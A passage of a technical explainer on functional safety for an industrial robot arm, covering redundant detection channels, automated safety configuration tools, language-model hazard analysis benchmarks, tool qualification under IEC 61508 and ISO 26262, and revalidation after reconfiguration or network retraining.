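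Peleska and colleagues base the independence of the hardware on separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Fog, snow and sand can still affect every camera. Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise a degraded image and raise an alarm, which is reasonable for dense fog because it hides everything. But a light haze may hide only the obstacle and leave the rails visible, so every channel could miss the obstacle without raising an alarm.

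Peleska and colleagues propose a statistical test for the image evaluation itself. A program identifies the pixels that were decisive for each channel's result, and a χ² test checks whether the decisive pixels of the two channels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Peleska and colleagues infer that the channels miss obstacles independently.

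This inference is doubtful because the two channels can miss the same car even if they rely on unrelated pixels. One may recognise the car by its outline and the other by its wheels, but darkness can hide both. A χ² test on a limited number of images can also overlook a weak relationship, and even a very weak one is enough to break the limit.

Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only for random hardware faults. They want to use newer standards for the faults that remain after training. They had no railway images, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed, so they tried their method of analysing networks on handwritten digits. The very low failure rate was therefore calculated from assumed miss rates and assumed independence rather than measured.

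### The price of needless stops

Every additional channel that can stop a machine adds its own false alarms. If each of the train's six channels raised one false alarm a day, and no two coincided, the train would brake needlessly six times a day. Peleska and colleagues consider letting the train continue when two of the three modules report a clear track. With channels that miss 4 percent of obstacles, this would raise the calculated rate to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than six times the limit. To meet the limit, the channels would need a miss rate of about 2.5 percent, and the calculation would still assume independence.

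A needless stop on the factory floor takes up a worker's time as well as the arm's, because someone has to walk over, check the zone and press reset. If each stop lasts two minutes, three needless stops an hour take up a tenth of the arm's working time. A humanoid could also fall each time it stops needlessly.

If needless stops lead workers to bypass the safeguard for one hour a year, and people approach the arm twice an hour, then two people a year will approach an arm that will not stop. PL d would allow two missed approaches in about 228 years of continuous running. People may be more careful when they know the safeguard is off, but a designer who lowers the detection threshold to catch a few more people also has to account for the bypassed hours.

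## Generating a safety configuration automatically

Besides a network that detects people, the arm needs a few dozen settings that specify where its zones end, how fast it may move in each, what stops it and what allows it to restart. Automated safety configuration uses software to produce these settings from a description of the machine. The software proposes a complete configuration, which might include an inner zone with a radius of 3.2 m, a stop function at PL d and a program for the safety controller.

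Automated risk assessment lists hazards and estimates how serious each one is, but a person still has to decide what to do about them. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl et al., 2025) covers software that updates its estimate while people and robots work together. The same limit applies there, because a higher estimate protects people only if it leads to a lower speed or a larger zone.

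Ordinary parameter setting begins after the configuration values have been chosen. A technician enters a radius of 3.2 m in the sensor's software, which sends the value to the device and reads it back. This confirms that the device received the value, but not that the radius is right. Verification compares a finished configuration with its requirements, and can reject a radius of 2.9 m without proposing a better one.

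### Seven steps, by hand and by software

An engineer who configures the arm by hand works through the steps in the table. The last column lists how software can contribute to each step.

| Step | Result for the arm | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the machine | Reach 1.3 m, standstill within 0.5 s, two visits an hour | Import the layout and the robot's program |
| List the hazards | The arm crushes someone against the machine tool | Search the layout for places where arm and people can meet |
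| Choose safety functions | Slow down, stop, restart only after a reset | Select from a library |
| Find the required Performance Level | PL d | Look it up, once someone has rated the risk |
| Set zones and speeds | Inner radius 3.2 m, outer radius 4.0 m, 250 mm/s in between | Calculate |
| Write the stopping logic | Three states and the rules for changing between them | Fill in a template |
| Check the result | Recalculation, program review, a walk into the zone | Recalculate, prove properties of the program |

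The outer zone is 0.8 m wider than the inner one because a person walks that far in the half second the arm may take to slow down.

Calculating the required Performance Level takes very little computing. A serious injury counts two points, frequent exposure one, and a hazard that people can't avoid one. Zero points give PL a, and each further point raises the level by one, up to PL e. This reproduces the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. The arm has three points, so it needs PL d. A program will always add the points correctly, but the result is wrong if the ratings are wrong. If the program rates the arm as avoidable because workers usually see it coming, the result is PL c, which allows three times as many dangerous failures.

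The early steps are much harder to automate than the later ones, and robot standards don't give a software developer a ready procedure for them. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 had six fairly prescriptive paragraphs on hazard identification and risk assessment. The 2025 edition replaces them with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100, the general standard for all machinery.

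Companies want to automate safety configuration mainly because the manual work is slow and they have to do it often. Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues point out in *Towards safety4.0* (2022) that any change to the process, product or layout requires a new search for hazards and may mean repeating the whole procedure for the European CE marking.

### From an information model to a state machine

One approach stores what engineers know about a robot cell in a structured database and derives the safety program from it. *Approach for an automated safety configuration for robot applications* (Koch, 2019) describes such a method from Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research. The input is an information model with entries for products, processes, resources and hazards. The method combines these entries with a model of safety functions and the safety standards to propose a state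 machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states and changes between them by fixed rules.

For the robot arm, the product entry would list the weight of a casting, the process entry the loading sequence, and the resource entry the arm's reach and stopping time. The hazard entry would record that the arm can crush someone. A stored rule could then link "moving robot, open access" to "stop when someone enters", and the method would add a stopped state to the program.

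An engineer still implements the proposed program in the conventional way. Koch illustrates the safety states with an application example, which makes the method easier to follow but gives no error rate. The method also takes the hazards as input, so it can only respond to hazards that someone has entered.

A related tool, the Failsafe PLC Configurator, helps engineers program safety controllers (safety PLCs). According to Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety technologies and tools*, the tool takes as inputs the components of the application and the chosen safety principles. It produces a specification for the controller and a checklist of tests, such as whether the robot stops when someone enters a laser scanner's field. The checklist is useful because someone has to go to the actual machine to run the tests, and may notice a problem there that isn't in the database.

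Bdiwi and colleagues, at another Fraunhofer institute, divide the choice of logic into four layers. The planner first selects how closely people and robot work together, on a scale from 1 to 4. This level determines which groups of operating modes are possible. Each mode has its own state machine, and each state machine has a list of required safety functions.

The first choice, between levels, determines how the robot restarts. At level 1, people enter only in exceptional cases, and the robot needs a confirmation before it restarts. At level 2, people and robot share a task, and the robot restarts by itself once they have left. The arm's workers fetch parts twice an hour as a normal part of their job, so a planner could reasonably select level 2. The logic would then omit the reset button, and the arm could restart while a second worker was standing behind the machine tool, out of the camera's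 view. Software can apply the four layers correctly and still produce this result, because the error is in a judgement about how people use the cell.

### Searching a simulated workplace for hazards

Simulation can automate part of the search for hazards. Fraunhofer IPA developed SARA (Simulation-based Automated Risk Assessment), which starts from a 3D layout of the workplace and a description of the processes. SARA uses machine learning to identify hazards, recommends how to configure the safeguards, and optimises them for cost, cycle time and flexibility, but people still rate the risks by hand.

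The institute's later tool is called CARA. El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs (2024), in *CARA*, explain how it works:

1. The user imports the layout and the robot's movements.
2. CARA calculates which areas people can reach and which the robot can reach, including the objects it carries. Where the two overlap, there is a hazard. For each one, CARA names the part of the robot and the part of the body involved, and estimates the force and pressure of a contact.
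3. The user rates the risks, then selects and positions safeguards such as fences, light curtains or laser scanners.
4. CARA calculates the safety distances, using the worst-case stopping time with the robot's load.
5. It searches for hazards again with the safeguards in place.
6. The user decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. If not, the process starts over.

In the example, two robots and a worker mount car wheels in a shared cell. The second robot's screwdriving tool is pointed and could injure a hand. Fences close off most of the cell, and a light curtain stops both robots when the worker reaches in. If the user places the curtain too close, CARA marks the risk as not reduced. Moving the curtain back would force the worker to stretch, and running the robots slowly all the time would reduce output. A person solved this by adding a laser scanner that slows the robots only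 when the worker approaches.

DENSO, which helped develop CARA, compared several robot cells designed with and without it and reported that CARA reduced engineering effort by over 55 percent. Fraunhofer IPA's *#5 CARA* gives a similar figure of 54 percent from customers. Both figures measure time, not whether engineers miss more or fewer hazards when they use CARA. CARA covers only stationary industrial robots and the mechanical hazards caused by their motion.

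A geometric overlap shows where contact is possible, but not which sequence of human actions leads to it. If a simulated worker can do one of ten things at each of ten moments, there are ten billion possible sequences, and trying them all at one second each would take 317 years. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) uses an optimisation algorithm to steer a human model towards high-risk behaviour, and finds hazards in an industrial robot cell this way. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) also searches by simulation, and contrasts this with expert systems that derive hazards from rules and with formal methods that check a mathematical description of the cell.

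The search covers only the movements the human model can make. If the simulated worker could walk, reach and bend but not crawl, the search would never find the gap that most pupils in IFA's test crawled through, however long it ran.

### Learning from past machines

A company that has configured hundreds of machines could try to train a classifier on its own decisions. In *Optimizing Safety Logic Device Selection with Machine Learning*, Stibor, Štohl and Štohlová Putnová (2026) did this for one decision, the type of device that evaluates the safety signals. The four classes range from a simple relay to modular safety controllers. Eight inputs describe each machine, including the required Performance Level and the numbers of safety functions, access points, safety inputs and safety outputs. Safety engineers had labelled each machine with the right class.

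The researchers compared 32 classification algorithms. On the machines used for training, the algorithms chose the same device as the engineers in 97 percent of cases on average. In cross-validation, where the device for each machine is chosen by a model trained without that machine, the average was only 58 to 59 percent. The best single result was 79.4 percent. In most of the errors the researchers examined, the algorithm chose a device with capabilities similar to those of the engineers' choice.

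These figures may rest on data from only 34 machines. The paper reports 306 machines, but every accuracy in its results is a whole multiple of 1/34, and 34 machines with nine entries each, counting the label, would give 306 entries. If the data covers only 34 machines, the best result is 27 correct answers out of 34, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 percent. Picking the best of many algorithms after the test also inflates the figure.

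An engineer can fairly easily notice a wrong choice of device by comparing the required inputs, outputs and Performance Level with the data sheet. The classifier also does only a small part of the job, because somebody has to find the hazards, choose the safety functions and determine the Performance Level before the eight inputs exist.

### Language models as safety engineers

Language models can start much earlier, from a written description of the machine. In *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots*, Fraunhofer IKS offers software that uses generative AI to identify hazards, derive safety requirements, plan tests and assemble the documents into a safety case. The institute calls human expertise indispensable and gives no error rates for the software.

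*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such work so far, uses 3,000 hazard analyses collected from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates or produces torque unintentionally. Given the driving situation, a model has to describe the hazard and rate how often the situation occurs, how severe the injury would be, and how easily the driver could still prevent it. A fixed table turns the ratings into a risk class from A to D, or into "QM", which requires no special safety measures.

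Wu and colleagues gave the test to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with three solved examples in the prompt. They scored the risk classes by macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally and is 1 for a perfect model. The best model scored 0.261. A simple program with a few hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The dangerous error is to rate a safety-relevant case as QM, because the case then gets no safety function. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had placed in classes A to C. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent. For class C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. Reviewers may trust an answer more when it comes with careful-looking reasoning, although such answers were wrong more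 often in this test.

Other errors were overcautious. In one case, a car was already slowing down from 40 km/h and a pedestrian was crossing 33 m ahead. The experts rated an accident as easy for the driver to prevent, which gives class B, while the model rated it as hardly preventable and assigned class D.

The models almost always identified the right people at risk, but the best score for describing how the accident happens was only 0.20 out of 1. The test itself may partly explain the low score, since one expert answer mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the printed scenario. Expert disagreement explains only a small part of the models' errors, because the two experts who reviewed each case agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations before settling the rest. Newer models may do better.

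A test on machinery had much better results. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested six models on assigning the required Performance Level (PL) to described hazards. When the prompt contained the explicit rules, accuracy was close to the maximum on hazards written in the standard's style, and the models remained reliable on engineers' free-form descriptions. When the prompt called for open-ended reasoning instead, the ratings were unstable and tended to be too high. The models reliably identified the rare hazards that require PL e only when given the rules, and they were also fastest with those prompts.

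The results of the two tests are compatible because the tasks differ. The machinery descriptions state or imply the severity, the exposure and the possibility of escape, so a model given the rules mainly has to extract three ratings and add up the points. In the car test, it has to work out from speeds and distances whether a driver can react in time. For the arm, a model could probably turn "can break bones, workers enter twice an hour, no time to escape" into PL d, but working out whether there is time to escape is harder.

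Both tests also give the model the hazard or the malfunction. When a model has to find hazards by itself, the results are mixed. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, a study in which engineers go through a plant and ask what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low or reversed. Only 19 to 37 percent of the generated scenarios made sense. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures, the last resort under European machinery law. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises earlier studies. In one, 64 percent of a model's answers contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands a model listed.

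A tool can make such output more systematic by using ordinary code to set the structure. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built one for STPA, a method for examining how a system's commands can cause harm. Fixed code creates four slots for every command, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. For the arm's stop command, these would include the command never being given and being given too late. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one.

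However, the model also lists the hazards and commands, and the code creates slots only for the listed commands. If the model leaves out the command that closes the gripper, the analysis has no slots for a dropped casting and still counts as complete. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The tool also checks each report for defects such as vague wording and unverified references to standards, and blocks distribution if it finds errors. These checks make the report easier to review, but a clearly worded requirement can still be wrong.

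### Reinforcement learning in a motor drive

*Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (Hasrat, Kang and Graulund, 2025) combines machine learning with proof for a commercial drive from Danfoss. A drive is the electronics that supply power to an electric motor. This drive has a safe torque off function, in which either of two channels can cut the motor's power, and a diagnostic unit that looks for faults in both channels.

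The target was a safe failure fraction (the share of failures that are either harmless or detected) of at least 90 percent. The researchers left out harmless failures, so their figure is the diagnostic coverage.

They described the drive as a set of state machines with clocks. A model checker, which examines every state the machines can reach, then confirmed 12 requirements, including that the motor is off within 28 milliseconds of the diagnostic unit's reaction to a fault. Next, they applied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that score well. The diagnostic unit detected 185 of 381 faults (48.5 percent) without learning and 290 of 319 (90.9 percent) with it.

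We can infer little about the real drive from this improvement. In the model, detecting a fault is a free choice between 0 and 1. Without learning, the choice is random, which explains why about half the faults go undetected. The learning program learned to choose 1 more often. A real diagnostic circuit detects a fault only if it measures something that the fault changes, and learning in this model cannot add such a measurement. The result of 90.9 percent probably reflects the scoring, which penalised detection rates above 90 percent as well as those below it.

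The proofs don't cover the learned behaviour. To make the proofs feasible, Hasrat and colleagues halted the model after 100 minutes of simulated time, in which the diagnostic unit runs about a hundred times. They removed that limit and made other changes before training for 10,000 simulated minutes. Engineers still have to decide which faults to consider, which requirements to prove and how to build a circuit that detects nine faults in ten.

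### An untrusted generator with a trusted checker

None of these generators is reliable enough for its output to be used in a machine unchecked, but that may not matter if a trustworthy checker rejects every bad proposal. The generator's mistakes then waste time rather than cause injuries. A neural network can propose a barrier function for the same reason, since a sound verifier rejects an invalid one however it was produced.

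Zone sizes suit this approach well. Suppose a language model proposes an inner radius of 2.95 m for the arm, leaving out the 250 mm that the separation distance includes for measurement error and late detection. A checker with a few lines of ordinary code adds the arm's reach of 1.3 m to the full separation distance of 1.9 m, gets 3.2 m and rejects the proposal, without having to identify the omission. It can also accept 3.3 m, which wastes a little floor space but protects people.

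The checker needs its own source for the inputs. If it uses the same stopping time as the generator and that time is too short, it will accept a zone that is too small. Someone therefore has to measure the stopping time on the actual arm and enter it separately.

Stopping logic is also easy to check, and its faults can be harder to see than a wrong number. Suppose the generator treats the outer zone as a ring around the inner one and writes these rules:

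- **At full speed:** if someone is in the ring, slow down.
- **At slow speed:** if the ring is empty, return to full speed. If someone is in the inner zone, stop.
- **When stopped:** if both areas are empty and someone presses reset, return to full speed.

The controller checks the rules for its current state in order and applies the first one that matches. The camera reports each person as a single point, so when a worker steps from the ring into the inner zone, the ring registers as empty and the arm returns to full speed. No rule for the full-speed state mentions the inner zone, so the arm stays at that speed with the worker beside it.

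A test with two people could easily miss this fault, because the second person keeps the ring occupied while the first enters the inner zone. A checker can go through all 24 combinations of the three states, the two areas (each empty or occupied) and the reset button (pressed or not). The arm must end up stopped in the 12 combinations where someone is in the inner zone. The generated rules fail this check, but they pass if the first rule in every state stops the arm whenever the inner zone is occupied.

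Real programs have timers, counters and dozens of signals, so there are far too many combinations to list. Many existing tools use bounded model checking, which covers only a fixed number of program cycles. If a controller runs its program every 10 milliseconds, 1,000 cycles are ten seconds of operation. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes a free tool that removes this limit with k-induction. The tool proves that a property holds for the first k cycles, and that if it holds for any k consecutive cycles, it also holds for the next one. The property therefore holds however long the controller runs. The tool accepts the three main formats for controller programs, including ladder diagrams, which look like relay wiring.

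Engineers have also used such proofs on real installations. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes how specialists at CERN, working as an outside service, verified a safety program at the GSI particle accelerator facility in Germany. The team had to model some of the program's components because the manufacturer keeps their inner workings secret and their behaviour depends on time. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, and with an outside service the operator doesn't have to train its own specialists.

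The checker can also be wrong, because tools of this kind first translate the controller program into another language, and *K-ESBMC* (2026) points out that nobody has proved the translation correct. If the translation gave stop commands priority regardless of their position, the tool would approve the faulty rules above, even though the real controller would follow them from top to bottom. *K-ESBMC* provides a precise, executable definition of what a ladder diagram does that developers can compare a translation against.

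### A hazard that nobody listed

The arm's gripper holds each casting with compressed air. Suppose the arm stops with a 20 kg casting 1.5 m above the floor, and the worker walks in to fetch a finished part. The gripper has a slow leak, so after a minute the pressure is too low to hold the casting, and it falls on the worker's foot with about 290 joules of energy.

The configuration can pass every check and still allow this accident. The inner zone has the right radius, the stop function meets PL d, the logic passes in all 24 combinations, and the arm stands still. The hazard list contained only the moving arm, so nobody wrote a requirement that the gripper must keep hold of its load after a stop, and the checker had no such requirement to compare the proposal with. A simple solution would have been, for example, a gripper that closes by spring force when the pressure drops.

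Simulation would probably not have found this hazard either, because CARA identifies places where a moving robot can touch a person, and this robot was standing still.

Checklists help with known kinds of hazard. ISO 12100 gives examples of typical hazards, including falling objects. A program can require an entry for each kind of hazard in each phase of the machine's life and stop until every entry is filled in. This would have made someone think about falling castings, but the engineer or language model could still have answered wrongly, for example with "not applicable, the gripper holds the part".

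Siddique gives three reasons why safety analysis is harder to benchmark than programming, where a test either passes or fails: no test before use can show that a list of hazards is complete, the right rating depends on where the machine stands, and five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system.

The remaining safeguard is a person who looks for missing hazards, and a generated draft can make that person less effective. Siddique gives several reasons. The draft influences which kinds of hazard reviewers consider relevant. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking the draft's contents, which leaves less time to look for omissions. They may also doubt a hazard that only they have noticed. Management shortens the schedule because the draft took only minutes to generate.

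In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80 percent of the hazards and a language model finds 60 percent. If they work separately and merge their lists, they find 92 percent, provided that their omissions are independent. Now suppose the engineer starts from the model's draft, and three of the effects each remove a fifth of the engineer's ability to find what the draft omits. The engineer then finds 41 percent of the omitted hazards instead of 80 percent, and the combined total is 76 percent, less than the engineer would find alone.

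The order of work therefore matters as much as the quality of the tool. Siddique also considers two arrangements that limit the model's role. In one, the engineer finishes a list before asking the model for gaps. In the other, the model only formats and cross-references. The 60 to 70 percent figure is an estimate, and the size of the other effects among safety engineers is uncertain. Siddique cites some evidence from another profession, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

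### How standards treat the tools

Safety standards have long dealt with software that helps to build a safety function, because a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. Establishing that a tool is fit for such use is called tool qualification. IEC 61508 distinguishes three classes of tool by the harm their errors can do:

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Example for the arm |
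|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the safety program | Text editor for notes |
| T2 | Can leave an existing fault undetected | Program that recalculates the zones or proves the logic |
| T3 | Can put a fault into the safety program | Generator for zones and stopping logic |

For a T3 tool, the standard requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, from either a record of successful use or systematic tests. Without this evidence, the developers need other measures to control the faults the tool may introduce. A new version of the tool needs a new justification.

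A language model is poorly suited to the first option because it has no specification that determines the right configuration for a given machine, the same request can produce different answers, and the provider may replace the model. Developers therefore have to take the second option and catch the errors afterwards.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the qualification a tool needs depends on whether an error in the tool could affect safety and how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If the process is very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. An independent recalculation can provide that confidence for a zone generator. For a tool that lists hazards, nobody can claim that later steps will reliably catch an omission, so the tool would need qualification at the strictest level. But qualification tests compare a tool's output with known correct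 answers, and there is no complete list of hazards to compare with.

Siddique considers the existing rules insufficient for this reason and because they do not account for how a draft affects its readers. Annex C of the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 addresses the qualification of AI tools but, according to Siddique, lacks a model of that effect. Siddique proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including the people.

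A manufacturer could test how well its engineers and their software identify hazards by using older machines whose accidents it already knows. They would receive only the original design documents, and the manufacturer would count how many of the accidents their hazard list covers. If the list covered 27 of 30 accidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 73 to 98 percent. The accidents would also have to be unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on published reports.

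## Reconfiguring and retraining after commissioning

Commissioning is the final round of checks before a machine goes into normal use. Those checks produce evidence about the arm with one network, one set of zones and one range of castings. The factory may later switch to heavier castings, add a robot to the cell or install a better network. How much of the evidence still applies depends on the kind of change.

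| Change | Example | Evidence that stays valid | What engineers still have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between approved configurations | The arm changes to heavy castings and loads a stored, larger zone | All of it, for each configuration | That the right configuration is active and the changeover is safe |
| Computing a new configuration in service | A mobile robot docks, and software calculates its permitted speed | Evidence about each device within its tested limits, and about the calculation | That the inputs are correct and the combination adds no hazard |
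| Replacing the network with a new version | The developers retrain it with more images of crouching workers | Evidence about the brakes, controller and wiring | The new miss rate, the response time and every property proved of the old network |
| Learning during operation | The weights change while the arm works | Evidence about safeguards that don't depend on the network | The same as for a new version, after every change |

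Even a switch between two approved configurations can be dangerous. Suppose the arm stops within 0.3 seconds with a light casting and 0.5 seconds with a heavy one, so the inner zone needs a radius of 2.88 m for light castings and 3.20 m for heavy ones. A worker may stand 3 m away while the arm handles light castings. If the controller loads the larger zone at the moment the arm picks up a heavy casting, the worker is already inside that zone and the arm can no longer stop in time. The controller must therefore load the larger zone first, check that it is empty and only then let the arm grip the casting. It must keep the larger zone until the arm has put the casting down.

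### Safety devices that announce themselves

Machines from different makers often exchange stop signals over dedicated cables, because their safety protocols are incompatible. Even one additional emergency stop button then means new wiring. Etz, Frühwirth and Kastner (2020), in *Self-Configuring Safety Networks*, propose a shared network that takes in a new device in four phases:

1. **Discovery:** the device announces its functions and searches for others that offer safety functions.
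2. **Validation:** the system checks whether the device is new. If so, an operator has to verify and acknowledge the change.
3. **Plausibility:** the system checks whether the devices match and whether their response and cycle times fit.
4. **Processing:** the devices start exchanging safety data.

In the planned prototype, a newly connected emergency stop button can stop a motor in one machine and a conveyor in another once the safety engineer has acknowledged it. Etz and colleagues were still building the prototype, so they had no figures for time saved or mistakes avoided.

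On the arm, the plausibility phase could catch a replacement scanner that responds 0.1 seconds too late, whose delay would otherwise leave the zone 160 mm too small. But a scanner mounted facing a wall would pass all four phases, because its messages look the same wherever it points. Whoever acknowledges the change therefore has to walk into the zone and check whether the arm stops.

### Reusing protective measures from earlier layouts

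Larger changes, such as adding a joint to a robot, require a new risk assessment. *Model-based Approach for the Automation and Acceleration of the CE-Conformity Process* (Siegert, Krispin and colleagues, 2021) proposes reusing earlier assessments. A database stores layouts that already conform to European requirements, along with the hazards and protective measures of each. A program called a reasoner compares a new layout with the stored ones.

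If the database contains the same layout and the standards behind it are still valid, the factory can reuse the documents. Someone still has to inspect the actual machine for errors such as wrongly attached wires. If the layout is new, the process has four steps:

1. The reasoner looks for protective measures that the change has removed or altered.
2. It searches for matching parts of earlier layouts and checks whether their measures are still adequate.
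3. A simulated person tries to get hurt by the new machine.
4. A safety expert looks for hazards that the software has overlooked.

The last step is necessary because, as Siegert and colleagues acknowledge, their rules and simulation can show that a layout is unsafe but not that it is safe. When a hazard exactly matches a stored one, the engineer can adopt the stored measure. If the hazard is only similar, the engineer has to judge whether the suggested measure is adequate, and if it is unknown, the engineer has to find a measure.

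In one example, a worker adds three modules to a three-axis robot for an assembly task. The database contains nothing comparable, so the robot has to go through the full procedure. When the worker later removes one module, the reasoner finds that the smaller robot is part of the approved one, with the same measures and no new hazards, so only the inspection and paperwork remain.

Removing a module can make a robot less safe. In another example, one module has a mechanical limit on its rotation, and without that module the robot can reach beyond the area its protective measures cover. Reusing a risk assessment can also repeat its mistakes. If the first assessment omitted the hazard of a leaking gripper, every layout that relies on that assessment may have the same gap. Siegert and colleagues have not yet measured how much time their method saves.

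### Certificates with conditions

Unlike an ordinary safety certificate, which covers a fixed machine, a conditional safety certificate covers a module before it is known which other machines it will be connected to. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of farm implements that control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling them. There are too many combinations of tractors, implements and displays to analyse in advance, so experts check each machine separately and record which safety properties it can provide under which conditions.

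A certificate has three kinds of entry. A guarantee is a safety property that the module offers to other modules, and a demand is one that it needs from them. Runtime evidence is a condition that someone or something must confirm on site, such as a temperature or an engineer's approval. The certificate links these entries with "and" and "or". In Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an online introduction to the method, a scanner's guarantee about the more distant surroundings holds if an engineer has approved the installation and either the far zone is empty or the approaching object moves at no more than 2 m/s.

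When modules join, software checks their certificates to confirm that every demand has a guarantee of the same type that covers the required range of values. During operation, a monitor in each module keeps recalculating which guarantees still hold. Schmidt describes a tool that generates these monitors. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the generated code has about 150 fixed lines and roughly ten more per entry, which is short enough for a person to review. The compiler for this code has not yet been validated.

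### A mobile robot docks at the cell

Suppose a mobile robot, a small arm on a wheeled platform, docks beside the machine tool to collect finished parts. It has three speed settings, and for each one its certificate requires enough time between the arrival of a stop signal and the moment a person could reach the robot.

| Speed of the mobile robot's arm | Time demanded |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.20 s |
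| 0.5 m/s | 0.35 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.60 s |

The cell has a laser scanner 200 mm above the floor, whose zone extends 2.1 m beyond the mobile robot's reach. Fraunhofer IESE calculates the time that a scanner can guarantee from the older form of the separation distance formula. For this cell, the calculation is:

(2,100 − 65 − 1,120) / 1,600 − 0.115 − 0.02 = 0.44 s

The 65 mm is the scanner's measurement tolerance, and the 1,120 mm allows for a person reaching over the edge of the zone. The scanner takes 0.115 seconds to respond, which includes two scans of 0.04 seconds each plus 0.035 seconds of processing. The network takes another 0.02 seconds to deliver the signal.

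A guarantee of 0.44 seconds meets the demand for 0.5 m/s but not the one for 1.0 m/s, so the mobile robot may work at 0.5 m/s. Its manufacturer didn't need to know the size of the zone, and the cell's builder didn't need to know the robot's stopping time.

The permitted speed depends on the cell's configuration. With a zone of 2.37 m, the robot could work at full speed. If dust caused false alarms and the technician set the scanner to wait for six scans instead of two, the guaranteed time would fall to 0.28 seconds and the speed limit to 0.25 m/s. A second, smaller zone of 1.75 m would guarantee 0.22 seconds, so the robot could keep working slowly while someone stood between the edges of the two zones.

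The monitors can use up some of this time. Fraunhofer IESE's monitors take a majority vote over recent samples, so that one faulty reading has no effect. With three samples and ten evaluations a second, the monitors can take 0.2 seconds to respond to the loss of a guarantee. That would leave 0.24 seconds, so the robot could work only at its lowest speed.

The combination can also contain a hazard that neither module has alone. If the robot docks 10 cm from the machine tool, it could crush a hand in the gap even though every demand has a matching guarantee. The software detects this hazard only if someone anticipated it and added a condition, such as a sensor reading that confirms the distance. Schneider and colleagues warn that safe components do not automatically make a safe system. In a similar example from Fraunhofer IESE, a health and safety engineer still has to approve the installation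 and check the speed settings.

The method has been tried mainly in research projects. *Plug-and-Produce... Safely!* (Hillen, Huck and colleagues, 2022) works through an industrial case of human-robot collaboration. Fraunhofer IESE and Hitachi have applied the certificates to mobile robots in logistics, where conventional safeguards must always be set for the worst case.

*Smart Safety* (Burchardt, Sprenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a related approach for a demonstration factory. Each module has a decision tree based on values such as robot speed and whether a door is open. One production module is safe by itself in only two of the tree's outcomes, and five others require a check of the neighbouring module. When a vehicle docks, a camera checks its orientation and the direction of the conveyor belts.

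Burchardt and colleagues note that IEC 61508 expressly advises against dynamic reconfiguration and artificial intelligence for SIL 2 to 4, a range that includes the arm's PL d. ISO/IEC report that both entries are under review for future editions. The advice makes more sense for a controller that rewrites its own program than for one that chooses between three speeds with measured stopping times.

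### Why a small retraining can change any decision

A new version of a network is harder to assess than a new zone because retraining affects more than the images that prompted it. Suppose a tiny network scores each object using two measurements, one for an upright outline and one for a low, rounded outline. It multiplies each measurement by a weight of 0.6, adds the results and reports a person if the score is at least 0.5. A trolley keeps stopping the arm, so the developers retrain the network with pictures of trolleys. Retraining changes only the second weight, which falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

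| Object | Upright outline | Low outline | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Crouching worker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Trolley | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

After retraining, the arm no longer stops for a trolley, but it also no longer stops for a crouching worker, even though the new training pictures contained no people. This happens because the simplified network's response to both depends on the same weight. A real network has far more weights and can usually tell trolleys from people, so most of its decisions stay the same, but nobody can tell from the changed weights which decisions have changed.

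Programmers can often confine the effects of a change in ordinary software to one part of the program, but updating a neural network usually changes weights across one or many layers (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*).

A new version can exceed the arm's limit on misses even if it changes very few decisions. Suppose it decides differently on one approach in 100,000, and a tenth of those changes are new misses. These alone would amount to one miss per million approaches, twice the limit. A test with 10,000 approaches would have a 90 percent chance of containing no changed decision.

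### Reusing proofs and tests after an update

An old proof doesn't apply to a new network, but it can make the new proof faster to find. Ugare and colleagues store the splits that a branch and bound verifier made for the old network, and start verifying the new one from the final parts, which the verifier was able to prove. In their small example, the original proof needs nine bound calculations, four on problems that were too large to prove and five on the final parts. Starting with the final parts takes only five, and dropping splits that had helped little reduces this to three.

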